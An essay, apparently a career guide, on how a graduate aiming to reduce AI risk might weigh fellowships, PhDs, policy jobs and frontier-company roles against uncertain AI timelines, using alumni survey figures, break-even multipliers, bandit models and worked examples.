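Most former fellows seem to find work in the field. MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, ran another survey in 2025, and now gives a single figure on its website. Anthropic and Horizon also publish figures for their own programmes.

| Alumni | Who collected the figures | Sample | Response rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS programmes | MATS, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% doing independent alignment research |
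| MATS cohorts up to mid-2025 | MATS, 2025 | 123, of whom 106 are in the breakdown | Not given; alumni chose whether to take part | 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations |
| All MATS alumni before 2026 | MATS website | Not given | Not given | 75% in AI alignment, transparency or security |
| Anthropic fellows | Anthropic | More than 200 in the programme | Not given | Over 65% published; over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time |
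| Horizon fellows | Horizon | "Dozens" | Not given | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs |

Each organisation collected its own figures and has a reason to look successful. The 2024 survey also had a response rate of 46%, so the true share of alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not respond worked on it, to 90%, if all of them did.

The 2025 survey is harder to trust. Its breakdown puts between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a leading AI company and nearly everyone at a safety organisation, so the categories must overlap or contain an error. The written summary instead gives 50% to more than 80% at safety organisations.

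Someone outside the programmes went through 647 profiles from nine fellowships, partly with AI tools, and found that 11% of the fellows had done another fellowship afterwards. The same person made a quick estimate, without a formal definition of safety work, that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

Even perfect records of where alumni went wouldn't show how much a fellowship had helped them. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and many of the people it accepts would have found work in the field without it. If 75% of fellows now work on AI safety and 60% would have done so anyway, the programme brought 15 of every 100 fellows into the field. It may also have helped some of the others start sooner or do better work, which a count of jobs leaves out.

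In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have existed without MATS, and 10% said that the programme had brought it forward by more than six months. Those who answered "possibly" may have had considerable doubt, and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit. One former machine learning engineer, however, thought it plausible that they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

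A better test would follow people who narrowly missed a place. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list for summer 2026, and comparing those who never got a place with the last fellows admitted would remove much of the difference in ability. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The 2025 survey suggests how fellowships help. Thirty-two alumni mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell who could work without close supervision. An extension of six months or more is therefore likely to help fellows show employers that they can work independently, in addition to giving them time to produce more work.

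### Comparing the paths

Ordinary jobs also teach people, so they are an alternative to fellowships and PhDs. The table's entries for output and ageing are rough judgements, and two jobs of the same type can easily differ more than the types themselves do.

| Path | Typical length | Useful output while training | Main capital gained | Where it carries over | Risk that the skills date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
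| PhD | 4–6 years | Low during classes, often high later | Research judgment, papers, a degree | Universities, research jobs, some policy jobs | High for current experimental methods, lower for judgment |
| Research fellowship | 3–15 months | About half, rising in an extension | A mentor's reference, collaborators, a first paper | Mostly within AI safety | Low, because she uses them at once |
| Policy fellowship | 3 months–2 years | Moderate in research, high in a government office | Contacts, knowledge of how policy gets made | Government and think tanks in the same country | Low, though contacts lose power after elections |
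| Junior job at a nonprofit | 1–3 years | Full | Knowledge of the problem, a record of finished work | Other AI risk organisations | Depends on the tasks |
| Safety job at an AI company | 2–4 years | High if the work reduces risk | Engineering skill, inside knowledge, savings | Industry and safety research | High for tools, lower for knowledge of how companies decide |
| Junior government job | 2 years or more | High if it deals with AI, otherwise low | Experience of institutions, trusted colleagues | Across government | Low |
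| Unrelated industry job | 1–5 years | None, apart from donations and spare-time work | Management or engineering skill, savings | Almost anywhere | High for routine coding, low for managing people |

The third column has a large effect on the formula's result. At a 15% discount rate, two years in an unrelated industry need a multiplier of 1.35, and five years need 2.1. Two years in a government office with an overlap of 80% need only 1.07. Ngo's case for starting outside the field therefore depends on the outside job producing a much larger improvement. It might do so if the alternative is a nonprofit where nobody has time to train new hires.

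A direct job has an overlap of 100% by definition, so there is no delay to make up, but she may learn slowly. A junior analyst who spends two years formatting other people's reports misses the training that a fellowship or a good outside employer would have provided. She can better judge how much she would learn by asking who would review her work, and how often, than by relying on the organisation's reputation.

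Reading alone can't replace government experience, as MATS heard, so a placement is valuable even if part of it has nothing to do with AI. But the best-known American placements may not suit a new politics graduate. Horizon describes its fellows as experts in their subjects, and the 15 people on TechCongress' list of 2026 congressional placements, *Where They're Serving*, are technologists. A three-month research fellowship or a junior post in a legislator's office is a more realistic start for her.

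The risk of skills becoming outdated is greatest on technical paths, because employers expect to need fewer junior staff to run experiments within two to five years. A fellow who learns to run experiments this winter could use the skill for most of that time, but a doctoral student who builds a six-year PhD around it may graduate after the demand has gone. The student would do better to use AI systems for the experiments and spend her effort on choosing good questions.

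### Jobs at frontier AI companies

People disagree most about jobs at the companies that build the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours says these jobs are among the best ways to gain career capital for work on AI, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). Employees see how the technology is developing, work with people who will influence it and earn a great deal. 80,000 Hours thinks career capital can matter more than direct impact for someone just starting out.

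The charity also says that most jobs at these companies speed up the creation of transformative AI, which leaves less time to make it safe. These include jobs selling products and raising money as well as building larger models. It makes an exception for jobs aimed at reducing risk, such as safety research, security and designing the company's safety policies, though some of this work also improves products. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI development, but it accepts exceptions.

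Harm enters the formula as negative overlap. Suppose the training years hold half the value, and a job building larger models does half as much harm as a direct job would do good. Then the overlap a is −0.5 and the multiplier M is 2.5, compared with 2.0 for a course that does neither good nor harm. She also has to leave that job to work on reducing risk. If there is only a 60% chance that she ever does, and she otherwise does neither good nor harm, M rises to about 4.2.

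That chance may be lower than she expects. Part of the pay usually comes as shares that employees receive only if they stay, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should. Colleagues who worry less about AI can also change her mind, though *Reasons for and against* notes that they might do so because they are right, which is hard to judge from inside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its employees' financial stakes to get them to sign agreements not to criticise it after leaving. A government or an independent testing organisation may also hesitate to hire someone who owns shares in a company it oversees.

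Some opponents reject even the safety jobs. One essay addressed to software engineers argues that safety research at these companies mostly enables or excuses the building of more powerful systems. It also questions how much career capital the jobs provide, on the grounds that the companies hire so selectively that anyone who can get a research job there can already do good research elsewhere, and that mentors have little time. This is a fair warning against judging the training by how capable the employees are. The argument is less convincing for fellowships, since successful fellows at Anthropic have come from physics and mathematics, and the company doesn't require experience in machine learning.

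Defenders of safety jobs at AI companies answer that outside researchers have to persuade someone at a company before their work changes a product, while an employee's manager can take her work directly to the people who decide. If time is short, outside research may not affect products soon enough. But a reader of *Reasons for and against* asked what career capital would be worth if transformative AI arrived within four years, and what a person would have given up to get it. On that timeline, the work an employee does at the company has to justify taking the job, because she may never use the capital anywhere else.

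Some people argue that taking a harmful job does no extra harm, since someone else would take it. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because an employer presumably hires someone it expects to do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

The job's title won't always show whether the work could make AI more capable. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine learning performance and reinforcement learning alongside safety and security, and research in either of the first two could do so. Before accepting, the graduate should find out what the team produced in the past year and who used it. If she thinks it is wrong to help build such systems, no multiplier will make the job acceptable to her. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong moral case against doing work you believe to be harmful, even if someone else would do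 it.

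## Trying options and changing course

Whichever offer the graduate accepts, she will learn how well the work suits her, which she can't know beforehand. A year at the think tank might show that she writes clear briefings faster than anyone else there, or that she dreads reading draft laws. Either discovery would help her choose her next job. She will make a series of choices, each with more information than the one before, whereas Levin compares the job and the degree as if she were choosing only once.

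*Option value* is the benefit of being able to choose later, when a person knows more. It can justify trying something that looks slightly worse on average than the alternative, provided it might turn out much better and the person can leave if it doesn't.

Lawsen stresses personal fit for other careers as well as for PhDs. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, he said that when someone could plausibly be great at several things, their match with a role matters far more than which role is best on average. This is an adviser's impression, but if he is right, people benefit a good deal from finding out early which roles suit them.

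### The multi-armed bandit

Mathematicians study this kind of choice through a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own unknown probability of paying out. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover a better one. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, describe the same conflict between learning which option is best and benefiting from it in medicine, where doctors want to find the best treatment but also want to give it to their current patients.

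The problem seemed almost impossible to solve until Gittins and Jones found a method in 1974. They showed that the gambler can give each machine a score that depends only on its own record, and then always play the machine with the highest score. Mathematicians call this score the *Gittins index*. It is the highest value the gambler can reach for this ratio by choosing when to stop playing the machine:

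expected discounted reward before stopping ÷ expected discounted time before stopping

*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) explains the index by comparing the machine with a safe one that always pays a known amount. The index is the safe payment at which the gambler would be equally happy to start with either machine, given that she can switch to the safe one at any time.

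Suppose each year in a new kind of job is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. The graduate knows nothing about the job, so she treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and expects half the years to go well. She could instead take a familiar job with a known success rate, λ. Each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, a *discount factor* of 0.9.

Her simplest plan is to try the new job for a year, keep it for good if that year goes well and otherwise take the familiar one. One good year would raise her estimate of the success rate to two-thirds, and all the later years together have a weight of 9. Trying the new job and taking the familiar one are then equally good when:

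(0.5 − λ) + ½ × 9 × (2/3 − λ) = 0

This gives λ = 0.64, so the new job is worth trying even if the familiar one goes well 60% of the time. The true index is higher, at 0.70, because she can keep learning after the first year.

### Fewer and quicker tests when time is short

The table shows how the index falls as the discount factor falls. Villar and colleagues give the values for 0.99. The other values are rescaled from Katehakis and Derman's *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials* (1985). The second column converts each discount factor into a planning horizon of T periods, using the rule of thumb in Goel and Goodman's *Lecture 5* (2009) that the factor is about 1 − 1/T.

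| Discount factor | Periods ahead | Index of an untried option | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In each row, the alternative is a familiar job that goes well 60% of the time. With 100 periods ahead, the graduate should try the new job and stay after one bad period, but leave after two bad ones. With ten or four periods ahead, she should try it but leave after the first bad period. With only two periods ahead, she shouldn't try it.

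A hazard rate of 10% a year gives a factor of 0.9 if each test takes a year. With three-month projects, she can run ten tests in two and a half years, as many as she could in ten years of year-long jobs. Quicker tests can therefore make up for some of the time she loses to a shorter horizon, as long as three months is enough to learn something.

The model fits careers only loosely. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) lists the features that make the index rule optimal, and one is that options don't change while nobody is using them. But while she works elsewhere, the think tank will hire someone else, and a skill she doesn't use may go out of date. What she learns in one job also changes how good she would be at another, which the model rules out.

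The rule also assumes a constant discount rate, but uncertainty about the hazard rate makes the right discount rate fall over time. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that the index rule is generally not optimal unless the discount rate is constant and the horizon is endless. In the paper's tests, though, with two options and short horizons, the rule behaved almost exactly like the best possible strategy. The options that disappear are probably a bigger problem for the graduate than the discounting. As of 2015, Villar and colleagues knew of no clinical trial that had used the index rule, even though medicine inspired much of the theory.

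### Which option to try first

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the order in which to try options when a single trial settles how good each one is. Heckman (2021) applies this rule to occupations in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*. Each option has a *reservation price*, the sure payoff that would make a person indifferent between taking it and trying the option, given the time and money the trial would take. She tries the option with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best payoff she has found is at least as high as every remaining reservation price.

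Suppose a trial costs 5 units of good. Policy research would turn out to be worth 80 or 60 to the graduate with equal probability, an average of 70. Campaigning has a 20% chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth 20, an average of 56. Leaving discounting aside, the reservation price R makes the expected gain above R equal to the cost of the trial:

- Policy research: 0.5 × (80 − R) = 5, so R = 70
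- Campaigning: 0.2 × (200 − R) = 5, so R = 175

She should try campaigning first, even though its average is lower and it will probably disappoint her. If it does, she can still try policy research. This plan is worth 87 on average, and trying policy research first and then campaigning is worth 86, so the order hardly matters here. She does much worse if she tries policy research, finds it pleasant enough and never tries campaigning, because that plan is worth only 65.

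### A three-month trial before a four-year commitment

Most real trials are less conclusive. Suppose the graduate is considering four years of technical research, perhaps through a PhD, and expects her work to matter for only those four years. She thinks there is a 40% chance that research suits her. She would do 10 units of good a year if it does and 2 if it doesn't. In a policy job, she would reliably do 5.

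She could also spend three months on a research project before choosing, producing nothing useful in that time. If the project correctly shows whether research suits her 80% of the time, it will look promising with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. Research then has a 73% chance of suiting her and is worth 7.8 a year, so she chooses it. If the project looks unpromising, research is worth only 3.1 a year and she takes the policy job.

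| Plan | Good done per year | Years left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy job now | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Research now | 5.2 | 4 | 20.8 |
| Trial that is right 60% of the time | 5.48 | 3.75 | 20.6 |
| Trial that is right 80% of the time | 6.24 | 3.75 | 23.4 |
| Trial that is always right | 7 | 3.75 | 26.3 |

The 80% trial adds 2.6 units after accounting for the delay, and it is worth doing whenever she has more than a year and a half left. A year-long trial with the same accuracy would be worth doing only if she had more than six years left. Even a year-long trial with perfect accuracy would beat the 80% trial only if she had more than about seven years left.

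These figures assume that the policy job will still be open after the trial. The trial is also useful only if its result could change her choice. If the policy job were worth 8 a year, the three months would be wasted, because she would take that job even after a promising project, which would put research at only 7.8.

Accuracy matters too, because a trial that is right 60% of the time is slightly worse than no trial. Lawsen thinks people often make their trials uninformative by "not trying hard enough to fail". They hold back some effort, so a mediocre result doesn't clearly show that the work is wrong for them. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, described doing this in a research job at Rethink Priorities. She hid early drafts and delayed publishing so that nobody could tell her the work was bad. Her research went fairly well, but she was never really open to finding out that she should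 do something else.

Lawsen suggests trying hard and setting a high standard for success, closer to excelling at the work and enjoying it than to getting by. People who rarely feel they are doing well should give a lot of weight to feedback from managers and colleagues. For the graduate, this means deciding in advance what result from her project would make her drop research, and showing a draft to someone experienced within a few weeks.

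### Evidence from people who changed course

The best experiment on big personal decisions is Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2016). He set up a website for people who were struggling with a decision and used a simulated coin toss to advise them whether to make a change. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job and more than 1,000 about going back to school. He surveyed people two and six months later.

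On important decisions, about 56% of people had followed the coin toss after two months. If the toss had made no difference, 50% would have matched it by chance, so a toss in favour of change made people about 12 percentage points more likely to change than a toss against it. People whose toss favoured an important change were happier six months later than those whose toss favoured staying put. In the version published in 2021, Levitt reports that they were also more satisfied with their decisions.

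If people judged such choices well, those who were truly undecided should have ended up about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. 80,000 Hours advises, in the subtitle of *Randomised experiment*, that someone genuinely unsure whether to quit probably should.

That lesson is reasonable for happiness but much weaker for impact, which Levitt didn't measure. Someone could be happier after leaving a stressful job in which she was doing a lot of good. The people who tossed coins had also chosen to visit the website, many didn't answer the later surveys, and six months is too soon to see how quitting affected their careers. Still, the study gives the graduate a reason to question staying in a job if, after a fair trial, she is staying mainly out of inertia.

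Liu and co-authors (2021) studied something closer to impact, the "hot streaks" in which artists, film directors and scientists produce their best work close together. A streak was more likely to begin after a person had explored a range of styles or topics and then concentrated on one. Exploring without then concentrating didn't have the same association with a streak. The study is observational, so talented people may be better at both exploring and choosing what to pursue. The people studied also had many years to explore and choose. The pattern supports a sampling period that ends in a commitment, but doesn't show how long that period should be for someone with a five-year horizon.

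### Which choices she can undo

Trying things is cheap only if she can go back. Rules differ between universities, employers and countries, so the entries below are rough.

| Step | How easily she can undo it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job | Usually easy, though leaving within weeks may cost her a reference | How long a fair trial would take |
| Deferring a course | Easy if the university agrees | Whether the funding carries over as well as the place |
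| Leaving a degree partway | Hard if she gets no qualification for the part she has finished | Whether she can take leave, or exit with a lesser award |
| Spending savings | Slow to reverse on a nonprofit salary | How many months' expenses she must keep |
| Giving up a student or work visa | Sometimes impossible | Her right to stay, before she resigns or withdraws |
| Missing an entry route for students or recent graduates | Often impossible | Eligibility dates |
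| Taking a strong public position | Hard, because people can find it years later | Whether she would still defend it if AI arrived late |

Other things being equal, she should start with the option that is less likely to be available later. The think tank is unlikely to hold the job open for her for two years, but the university might let her defer her place for one.

Suppose someone is choosing between a job and a master's. The job has a 60% chance of going well, in which case it is worth 10, and is otherwise worth 4. The master's is worth 7 now, or 6.5 after a year's delay. The job alone is worth 7.6 on average. If they can defer the master's and switch to it when the job goes badly, taking the job is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.5, or 8.6. The right to defer adds 1 unit, so it is worth asking the admissions office for it, even if that is awkward. But if short timelines reduce the value of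 the delayed degree to 3, they would stay in the job even if it went badly, and the right to defer would add nothing.

### A best guess, alternatives and a fallback

In the SuperDataScience podcast interview *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd recommends organising these choices into three plans. Plan A is a person's best guess at what to aim for, and plan B covers the nearby alternatives if that doesn't work. Plan Z is what they would do if everything went wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with a friend.

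The graduate's plan A might be AI policy research at the think tank. Her plan B could include a legislator's office or a policy fellowship, and her plan Z could be tutoring while she lives with her parents. Todd finds that people's fear of failure is often vague, and that working out what would actually happen can make a risk look more manageable. If she can't find an acceptable plan Z, he takes that as a sign to reconsider plan A and first do something that lets her take more risk later. For someone with debts or a visa tied to one employer, that could mean a year of ordinary paid work, even when starting at once looks better on the break-even multiplier.

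Todd also argues for thinking hard about the choice. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, so making it 1% better would justify 800 hours of planning, or 20 weeks of full-time work. He set AI timelines aside in this calculation. If only five years of someone's work will matter, or about 10,000 hours, a 1% improvement justifies 100 hours of planning, or two and a half weeks.

One mistake that Lawsen and Rodriguez discuss is constantly considering other careers that might have more impact. This takes time and makes it harder to judge whether the current job is a good fit. Someone who spends every weekend on job boards can't easily tell whether her work is mediocre because the job doesn't suit her or because she is distracted.

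Someone who frequently compares her job with others also makes bad moves, because her estimates of other jobs contain errors, and the job that looks best in a given month is often the one she has overrated most. If changing jobs means losing six months of useful work, the new job must be at least 14% better to make up for it when she has four years left, and at least 33% better when she has two.

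In the bandit model, Chakravorty and Mahajan show that the gambler can pick the machine with the highest index and keep playing it until its results reach a stopping point, without looking at the others in the meantime. The graduate can't ignore the outside world to that extent, because jobs open and close and forecasts change. But when she starts a job, she could schedule reviews, perhaps after six months and then once a year, and write down what would make her leave. Between reviews, she would reconsider only after a major change, such as an unexpected job offer or a shift in her timelines big enough to alter the decision.

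## When each rule of thumb gives the right answer

Few people will redo these calculations every time a job opens or a forecast changes. Most will rely on a rule of thumb, and four are common:

- Act as if time is short: do whatever would achieve the most if transformative AI arrived at the earliest date you find plausible.
- Build career capital first: do whatever will make you most useful later, even if you achieve nothing in the meantime.
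- Take the most useful job that also trains you: of the jobs you can get that would prepare you for better ones, take the one whose work does the most good now.
- Plan for somewhat later than the shortest scenario: prepare for AI arriving a few years after the earliest plausible date.

### When the rules work and when they fail

Acting as if time is short is right for someone who can do useful work before the earliest date AI might arrive and still prepare for later dates afterwards. The work must also have enough extra leverage to make up for the chance that AI comes later. A senior researcher halfway through an urgent safety project probably meets all these conditions.

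Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that he often saw people doing organising work they disliked because it would help sooner, when they should have been finding out whether they could be researchers. He considers it one of the biggest red flags when someone chooses work for this reason even though it clearly doesn't suit their skills. He also worries about new graduates who turn down a top engineering internship to do research alone. They get little feedback, and employers find it hard to judge their work.

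Building career capital first is right when the gain exceeds the break-even multiplier and no available job would teach the same things. Lawsen compares a career to £1 million that a lottery winner can give away only at £1,000 a year. The winner should care about how much good the whole million does, so she might sensibly spend some of it on finding out where to give the rest. One of his examples is a student who excels at computer science but spends much of her energy running an effective altruism club she doesn't enjoy. He would rather she handed the club to someone else and got very good at AI.

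This rule fails for people who could already get the job they are preparing for. If two years of work would improve someone as much as a two-year degree, the degree is not the better choice for impact, however late they expect advanced AI to arrive.

The rule of taking the most useful job that also provides training usually gives the right answer when a person has a good offer in the kind of work she wants to do later. Lawsen says that someone who wants to be a research engineer, and has an offer from an organisation whose alignment team she thinks highly of, should just accept it. He also thinks an excellent manager can justify taking an early job that looks quite a bit worse in other ways. But the rule doesn't help someone without offers, and it can mislead someone whose target job requires a qualification. A would-be professor could spend five productive years at a nonprofit and still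 need a PhD.

Todd advises young people to plan for somewhat later than the shortest scenario. This suits someone whose ability is growing quickly and who can finish preparing before the middle scenario. It is wrong for an official who already advises a minister on AI, because she would give up influence she has now for a modest improvement later. It also fails for anyone who keeps moving the date, because someone who is always preparing for four years ahead never does the work. Such a person should choose a calendar year and move it only when their forecast changes.

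### Lawsen's case against rushing

Lawsen argues that even someone with short timelines doesn't have to start working on AI immediately. In his example, a person with a median estimate of ten years until AI arrives might give a 15% chance to the next three years, 35% to the seven after that, 25% to the following seven and 25% to the century after that. The year when AI is most likely to arrive may not be the year she can do the most good, because she will get better at the work. Someone who needs five years to become useful can't help if AI arrives sooner, so that possibility shouldn't affect their choice.

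He makes the same point about research. If solving alignment takes a seven-year project, people should start it even if they see a 90% chance that AI arrives first, because nothing shorter would work. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, felt less guilty about not working on AI governance after someone pointed out that if AI came soon, the people who could help would be those already in mid-career.

Lawsen also expects most of the useful alignment work to happen very close to AGI, when researchers will know more about what they are dealing with. He accepts that this is controversial. If he is right, a researcher with ten years left might reasonably spend seven or eight of them preparing. To break even, eight years of preparation with no useful output must multiply the researcher's later productivity by 5 if every year is equally valuable, but only by 2 if the last two years hold half the value.

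That plan depends heavily on the date. On Kokotajlo's forecast, preparation that starts in 2027 and takes eight years has only about a 30% chance of ending in time. Lawsen (2023) says in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that uncertainty favours preparation, because a person who turns out to have longer will already be in a strong position. But Lawsen concedes that a flatter forecast can give very early dates more probability, which makes waiting riskier.

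Lawsen's argument is strongest for people who can't help soon. Someone who could master a narrow policy question in a year can't ignore the possibility that AI arrives in 2029 just because a PhD would take six years. Lawsen says that someone who knew AI would arrive within a few years and make all later work useless shouldn't plan a 15-year career with ten years of preparation.

### Four people, four calculations

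The cases below all use the same weights for work done in each year, so that the comparison between people is fair. Each of 2027 and 2028 counts for 25 points, each year from 2029 to 2032 for 7, and each year from 2033 to 2036 for 5.5, for a total of 100. These are close to the leverage-adjusted weights in the earlier comparison of a job with a master's. A flatter set, with no adjustment for leverage, gives 12.5, 10.5 and 8.25 points a year for the same three periods.

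The formula with overlap then becomes:

M = 1 + useful work lost during preparation ÷ weight of the years after it

In the table, "early usefulness" is how useful someone would be during the preparation years if she started work at once, as a share of her later usefulness on the same path. "Overlap" is the share of that early work she would still do while preparing. These figures and the gains are guesses for readers to replace with their own.

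| Person | Preparation | Alternative | Early usefulness | Overlap | M, early years count most | M, flatter weights | Assumed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year undergraduate | Three more years of university | Leave with no job offer | 20% | 50% | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Graduate with two offers | Two-year master's | Three-month fellowship, then a job | 50% | 20% | 1.40 | 1.13 | 1.2 |
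| Machine-learning PhD student | Finish in one year | Leave for a safety job | 80% | 60% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Junior civil servant | Four years on a general management track | Move to the AI team now | 60% | 10% | 1.96 | 1.46 | 1.4 |

The undergraduate should stay at university and build career capital. The next three years hold 57 points, but without a job she would achieve only about 11 of them, and she could do half of that work in her holidays. Staying therefore loses her 5.7 points. She has 43 left after graduating, so the degree needs to make her only 13% more useful to make up for that loss. The first-year student in *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* also chose to invest, but that student's numbers implied a multiplier of 3.5, because the student expected a newcomer's sprint to do more good on short timelines than on medium ones.

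A real job offer could reverse the undergraduate's result. If she would be 80% as useful in the next three years as later, and could still do half of that work while studying, the multiplier rises to 1.53, just above the assumed gain of 1.5. Leaving becomes better once her early usefulness passes about 75%. The degree's gain would probably shrink too, since she would also be learning at work. A leave of absence would let her test this without giving up her place.

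Acting as if time is short and building career capital first give the graduate different answers, and both are defensible. If she took the fellowship, she would be only half as useful as usual over the next two years, because she would spend part of that time learning and looking for a job. Even so, the master's would have to make her 40% more useful to be the better choice, so a 20% gain isn't enough. With the flatter weights, a 13% gain would be enough, so the master's is the better choice. The answer changes when 2027 and 2028 together have less than a third of the total weight. If the university will defer her place, she can do the fellowship first and decide about the master's once she knows whether the fellowship has led to a job.

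The PhD student should finish, and the rule of planning for slightly later than the shortest scenario gives the same answer. Finishing loses her 8 points, so the degree has to make her later work at least 11% more valuable to make up for that. Overlap, the share of her possible safety work that she would still do during the final year, matters most here. If it is below about 44%, perhaps because her thesis is about something else, a 15% gain no longer justifies staying.

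Arguments against starting a PhD apply much less to her. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out that PhDs take three to seven years, and that students may wait months to learn whether a project worked and meet a supervisor only once a week. Someone who plans a PhD mainly to gain skills or credibility should take these drawbacks seriously and consider direct work instead. But this student can't get her earlier years back, so she should compare only the remaining year with what finishing would add. She can also still leave if her forecast shortens in the spring, but returning after leaving would be harder.

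The civil servant, who works on transport, can transfer to her government's AI team now or spend four years on a management track that might lead to a senior AI post. Suppose the track gives her a 10% chance of such a post, in which she would be five times as useful as on the AI team. Otherwise, she would be only as useful as if she had transferred. On average, the track would make her 1.4 times as useful, well below the 1.96 times she needs, so she should transfer to the AI team, where she would do useful work and be trained. The management track becomes better if her chance of the post is above 24%, or above about 12% with the flatter weights. She can estimate that chance by finding out how many people who joined the track five or ten years ago now hold such posts.

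### Comparative advantage

These four people have each chosen without considering what the others will do, but they should consider it if they all want to reduce AI risk. A person's *comparative advantage* is the job in which she adds most to what the group achieves, which may not be the job she does best.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with two people and two jobs. Carlie would do 7 units of good in outreach or 2 in research, and Dave would do 4 in outreach or 1 in research. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they achieve 8 units in total, compared with 6 if they swap. Dave should therefore do research, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach.

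The same reasoning applies to career stages. Suppose a senior researcher would do 10 units of good by working for an early arrival of advanced AI or 12 by preparing for a late one, while a student would do 1 unit by working for the early date or 6 by preparing for the late one. Although the senior researcher would do more good in either role, together they achieve 16 units if she works for the early date and the student prepares for the late one, and only 13 if they swap. The student gains more by waiting (5 units, compared with 2 for the senior researcher), so the student should usually be the one to wait.

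Early-career people also have less to lose by changing field. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* notes that a major switch makes more sense for them than for someone with long experience in one area. It also warns that people judge their comparative advantage against inconsistent groups. A politics student may be the best programmer on her course but an ordinary candidate for a research engineering job, where she would compete with computer scientists. Her knowledge of parliament might be more unusual among them.

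### What happens if everyone follows one rule

If every newcomer acted as if time were short, the field would have plenty of people in 2028 but few with the long experience that some senior posts require in 2036. If they all built career capital first, hardly any would be working on AI risk if AI arrived in 2028. If they all took the most useful job that also trained them, they would crowd into existing posts and neglect work that has no job opening, such as founding a research field that will matter in ten years. If they all planned for a somewhat later date, the field could be short of people at both the earliest and the latest dates.

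80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends treating a community's work as a portfolio. Members can specialise more, spread out more and try more things to gain information than they would if each acted alone. A career with a one-in-ten chance of great influence is a worrying bet for one person, but if 50 people make similar bets, about five should succeed.

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model of allocating effort across dates helps show how a field should divide its work. He argued that his colleagues and contemporaries were in a special position, because many people could still work on late risks but only those around at the time could work on early ones. He wanted separate efforts for early and late arrival of AI, rather than one strategy for both.

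His assumption that each doubling of work adds the same benefit also gives a formula for the best split. Let p be the probability of early arrival, W the work that today's field can do before the early date, and F the work that later recruits will do for the late one. The last year of work on each date adds equal expected value when the total work on each is proportional to its probability. The share of today's work to aim at early arrival is therefore:

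share = p × (1 + F/W), up to a maximum of 100%

If AI has a 25% chance of arriving early and nobody else will join the field, a quarter of today's work should go to preparing for early arrival. If later recruits will do as much work as today's field, the share rises to half. If they will do three times as much or more, everyone in the field today should prepare for early arrival. This formula overstates the case for early work because it assumes that nothing done today attracts more people.

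Cotton-Barratt's second model exaggerates in the opposite direction by assuming that extra work on a problem increases all later work on it in proportion. The best split of the work done so far then matches the probabilities, so early-arrival work would get 25% however many people join later. He concluded that late-arrival work is useful mainly for attracting more people and should be designed to do so.

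In his 2023 reply to Lawsen, Todd suggested a split of this kind. If timelines of under ten years, medium timelines and long timelines were equally likely, he thought the best allocation of people might be 70%, 15% and 15%. Under the formula above, that would be right if later recruits did about 1.1 times as much work as today's field. Todd offered the split only as an illustration, but even it would have 30% of people preparing for dates more than ten years away.

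Nobody knows the real split between work for early and late arrival. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought people avoided early-arrival work because they would look silly if AI came late. In 2026, Ord, writing for Forethought, thought that people working professionally on the AI transition were already hedging strongly against early arrival and might even be betting on it, though he said he couldn't see everything they were doing. He was much more confident that governments, academics and the rest of civil society were doing too little to prepare for early arrival.

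### An ideal allocation or personal fit

A person can know the best split for the field and still not know which part to join. Tristan Cook, the commenter who argued against Lawsen that shorter timelines should raise the bar for a PhD, wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do one, given their personal fit. As far as he knew, nobody had done this. He worried that Lawsen's post would push more people into PhDs when he wanted fewer.

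Cook also distinguished the claim that timelines never matter much to the decision from the claim that they don't matter much given the adviser's own forecast. Cook rejected the first claim, and thought anyone making the second should explain how their advice would change if their forecast did.

In the thread, Lawsen opposed planning the field's careers centrally, and in the interview he explained why. Applicants know little about who else is applying, and underconfident people may wrongly leave a job to others, whereas employers can compare everyone who applies. He therefore advises people to apply for the jobs where they would do the most good and let hiring managers choose.

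He makes an exception for someone with two offers that suit her equally well. She can ask each employer how close the next candidate came. If one has three other strong applicants and the other has searched for nine months without finding anyone good enough, she should take the second job.

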